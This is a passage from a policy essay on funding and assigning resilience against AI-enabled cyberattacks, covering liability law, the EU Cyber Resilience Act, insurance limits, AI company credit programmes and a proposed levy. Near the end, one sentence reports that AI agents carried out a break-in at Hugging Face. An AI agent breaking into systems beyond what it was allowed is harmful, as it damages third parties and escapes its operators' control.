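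The table also assumes that the hospitals have $12 million to spend. If they don't, no incentive can make them act. Only the developer acts, so even the best rule leaves a total cost of $68 million. A $12 million grant to the hospitals would then prevent $30 million of losses.

Work on resilience also need not relieve developers of responsibility. Casper and Mindermann (2026) coordinated more than 100 contributors from 13 countries to produce *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which made societal resilience a main research area because prevention was failing too often. It also concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them.

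### Making developers liable

Liability gives a developer an incentive to prevent harm by letting victims sue for their losses. Steven Shavell, an economist of law, compared liability with regulation in 1984. Liability works better when a company understands its risks better than a regulator does, because the company can then choose the cheapest precaution. It works badly when the harm could exceed everything the company owns, or when victims are unlikely to sue.

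AI misuse has all of these features. Developers usually know their models better than officials do. But no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and once the damage is enough to bankrupt a company, a larger disaster costs it nothing extra. A hospital that is attacked may never learn which model the attacker used, especially if the attacker ran open weights on a private computer and left no records with a developer. Even if the hospital finds out, a court may decide that the attacker, not the developer, caused the loss.

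A European directive adopted in 2024 removes some of these obstacles. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of carelessness. A hacker's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce that liability. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, so a hospital couldn't use it to recover the cost of a break-in. It also helps victims of faulty software more than victims of AI misuse, because a model that writes a working attack isn't obviously defective.

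Regulators can act before anyone suffers a loss. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the European Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can use this power without waiting for an attack, tracing it to a model or proving what it cost, though a fine doesn't compensate a hospital that has been attacked.

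### Duties on software makers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act assigns duties further down the chain, to the companies that make connected products and software. It could eventually help hospitals and utilities a good deal, because a manufacturer can fix a flaw once for all its customers. As of December 2026, manufacturers have to report attacks, but the duties meant to prevent them don't take effect for another year.

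| Duty | Starts | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Report flaws that attackers are using, and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 | Yes, for products already on sale too |
| Tell affected users | 11 September 2026 | Yes |
| Design products securely and assess their risks | 11 December 2027 | No |
| Handle flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if shorter | 11 December 2027 | No |

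The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* requires a manufacturer to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about an exploited flaw, a fuller report within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Prompt warnings could let a hospital disconnect a vulnerable system, but the reporting duty doesn't set a deadline for the fix.

Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* notes that the Act's main duties will apply to a product sold before December 2027 only if somebody substantially modifies it. A controller that a utility buys in 2026 and keeps for 20 years could therefore remain exempt the whole time.

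The Act doesn't cover some of the most exposed products. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* lists medical devices, which have their own EU rules, among the exemptions, so the Act won't help with the old scanners that hospitals couldn't update before WannaCry. The Act also exempts noncommercial open-source software, which spares volunteers the paperwork but leaves them without help. It doesn't cover software that people use only through a browser either, so it does little to bind a developer whose model runs on its own servers.

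The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* reports that national authorities will enforce the Act. Enforcement may vary because these authorities may differ in money and skill. Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance* adds that the common technical standards many firms would use to check their own products are not yet available. If the standards arrive late, small manufacturers, which get no exemption for their size, will have the most trouble meeting the 2027 deadline.

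### What insurance can and can't carry

An insurer can charge a hospital less if it keeps tested backups, and can refuse to cover one that doesn't. Insurers have raised safety standards this way before. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* credits independent testing bodies such as Underwriters Laboratories with helping to make electricity safe. American insurers backed that laboratory in the 1890s because electrical fires were costing them money.

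Insurance works well for fires because fires in different cities are mostly independent, so premiums from the many buildings that don't burn can pay for the few that do. But a flaw in widely used software can hit thousands of policyholders on the same day. After the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, the analytics company Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 per cent. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has also required standalone cyber policies to exclude some losses from state-backed attacks. Insurance can therefore help with ordinary ransomware, but someone else has to plan for the largest events.

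Responsibility usually falls to the government. After the 2025 cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover, the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to the company, which had reportedly failed to arrange cyber insurance. The guarantee was meant to protect suppliers who had done nothing wrong, which is a good reason to intervene. But other large firms could reasonably conclude that they can go without insurance too. A government can limit this incentive by helping suppliers directly, or by agreeing in advance to support only firms that carry insurance and test their backups.

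### Money promised and money spent

Some AI companies have offered to cover part of the cost. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a $35 million fund, paid entirely in credits, for organisations that help open-source maintainers. The fund followed the company's Glasswing credits and donations. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced a much larger programme for utilities, local governments, small banks and others with limited security budgets.

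The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, makes its own grants. In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion for AI resilience and health research combined, without giving a time frame (WTOP News, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026). The table compares these sums with some government funding for the same kind of work.

| Source | Sum | What recipients get | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
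| **Anthropic, Glasswing** | Up to $100 million | Use of its models | Committed in April 2026 |
| **Anthropic, Glasswing** | $4 million | Cash | Paid |
| **Anthropic, open-source fund** | $35 million | Use of its models | Announced in August 2026 |
| **OpenAI, Frontline Defenders** | $1 billion | Subsidised use of its models, training and support | Announced in September 2026, for use within six months |
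| **OpenAI Foundation, first resilience grants** | Over $130 million | Grants | Not yet final when announced |
| **OpenAI Foundation, wider pledge** | $25 billion | Grants for resilience and health research | Pledged, with no end date |
| **US grants for state and local cybersecurity** | $1 billion over four years from 2022 | Grants | Provided by Congress |
| **CISA** | About $2.9 billion in 2024 | Federal staff and services | One year's budget |

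These rows can't sensibly be added up, because they describe very different things and some of them overlap. For example, the resilience grants are presumably part of the $25 billion.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the $1 billion as credit for OpenAI's own products. Credit valued at list price costs a company less than its face value. For Glasswing, Anthropic offered $25 in credits for every dollar it offered in cash, but by May the shortage was of people, and credits can't pay salaries.

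More cash might have paid engineers to clear November's backlog of 4,458 reported flaws. If each flaw took an engineer 20 hours, the work would take about 50 working years, or $7.5 million at $150,000 a year. That is less than a tenth of the Glasswing credits. This rough estimate is probably too low, because new engineers would first have to learn the code, and maintainers would still have to approve their changes. But clearing the backlog would be a good use of the money even at three times the price.

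The foundation has further to go between pledging and spending. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that it paid out about $7.6 million in 2024. In March 2026 it promised at least $1 billion within a year, for all its programmes. By October it had announced about $405 million across four of them:

- $100 million for research on Alzheimer's disease
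- over $125 million for health data, which Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, describe
- over $130 million for AI resilience
- $50 million for community groups, listed in the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026)

About a third of that total is for resilience, and that money has to cover model safety and research on young people as well as biological and computer security. Still, this is a very large increase on 2024, and the foundation may have made other grants.

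Government money isn't always steadier than company money. The Trump administration proposed cutting CISA's budget by about $495 million for 2026. In September 2025 CISA also stopped funding the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which warns local governments about attacks and helps them respond. A year later, OpenAI chose the same centre for a pilot that trains staff at water systems and public bodies. The training is useful, but local governments now depend partly on a company's goodwill for help that taxpayers used to fund.

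### The objection to money from AI companies

A funder whose wealth comes from AI has an interest in how people see the risk. The OpenAI Foundation's main asset is a 26 per cent stake in OpenAI, worth about $130 billion in March 2026. A serious AI disaster could cut the value of that stake just when hospitals needed the money. Grant recipients may also hesitate to criticise the company, and lawmakers may feel less urgency to tax or regulate an industry that already appears to be paying.

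Credits also raise a commercial concern. In September OpenAI offered verified government defenders half-price access to one tier of its security models. A small utility that builds its procedures around a subsidised tool may later have to pay full price or rebuild them. OpenAI announced its US$1 billion commitment while under scrutiny for its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), so it had reputational reasons to be generous.

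None of this is a good reason for a hospital to refuse the help. An AI company's money buys the same respirators as a government's, and the companies are moving faster than most legislatures. It is better to keep the donor out of decisions about how the money is spent. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* describes one example, the UK AI Security Institute's research fund of more than £27 million. OpenAI contributes to the fund but says it has no influence over which projects the institute chooses.

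A compulsory levy would be a more dependable source of money, because a company couldn't stop paying when its priorities changed. The United States taxes vaccines at 75 cents a dose for each disease they prevent, and uses the money to compensate people injured by vaccines. A levy of 0.5 per cent on $100 billion of AI revenue would raise $500 million a year, about twice the annual average of the state and local grants. The levy would be less fair to careful developers, since they would pay the same rate as careless ones, and legislators would have to stop the treasury from spending the money elsewhere.

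### Technology problems and power problems

In August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* that much of this debate blames AI for harms that come from economic incentives. A model that mixes up facts has a technical problem. But if an AI assistant saves a doctor time, market incentives determine whether the doctor spends it with patients or managers give that doctor five times as many patients and dismiss the other four doctors.

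They therefore reject pauses in research, bans on new data centres and federal screening of models, because these leave the incentives unchanged. They want companies to pay the energy and environmental costs of AI. They also want higher taxes on profits, stronger antitrust enforcement, and a legal duty on companies to consider more people than their main shareholders. They cite Apertus, a Swiss model that public institutions built with existing public computers, as evidence that AI can develop without serving private profit.

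Their argument explains much about who is exposed. Unpatched hospitals often lack money rather than technology, and Steffenson also attributes companies' decisions to connect everything to incentives. The argument is less convincing about dangerous capabilities. A publicly owned model that could help someone make a pathogen would be just as dangerous as a private one. Schneier and Sanders praise Chinese developers for giving away cheap, efficient models, but a free model can also give attackers new skills, as GLM-5.3 did. Antitrust cases also take years, while the buffer before Mythos Preview's skills spread lasted less than five months. Limits on models and reform of incentives address different parts of the harm, and limits can give reform time to take effect.

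### A procedure for assigning the work

Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar, argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. A planner can start with that rule, but also has to check whether that party is within reach and whether its actions would protect everyone at risk.

1. **Who can act most cheaply?** Compare the cost of preventing the same amount of harm at each step. A software maker can usually repair a flaw for less than its customers would spend working around it, and a large hospital may do best to pay for a weaker neighbour's technician.
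2. **Who can be held to it?** The actor must be identifiable, within reach of the law and able to pay, and somebody must be able to tell whether it did the work. If it fails any of these tests, give the duty to the next cheapest actor, or pay for the work publicly.
3. **Who is left exposed?** List the people whom the first two answers don't protect, and assign each group a budget and a date.

If the software that controls pumps at a European waterworks has a flaw, the manufacturer can fix it most cheaply. As of December 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act requires the manufacturer to report an attack on the flaw, but a regulator can't yet use the Act to make it support the product for five years. A waterworks with an old controller may never get the fix, so the government should pay for a mechanical pressure valve there, and for someone to maintain it, without waiting for the manufacturer's support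 duties to begin in 2027.
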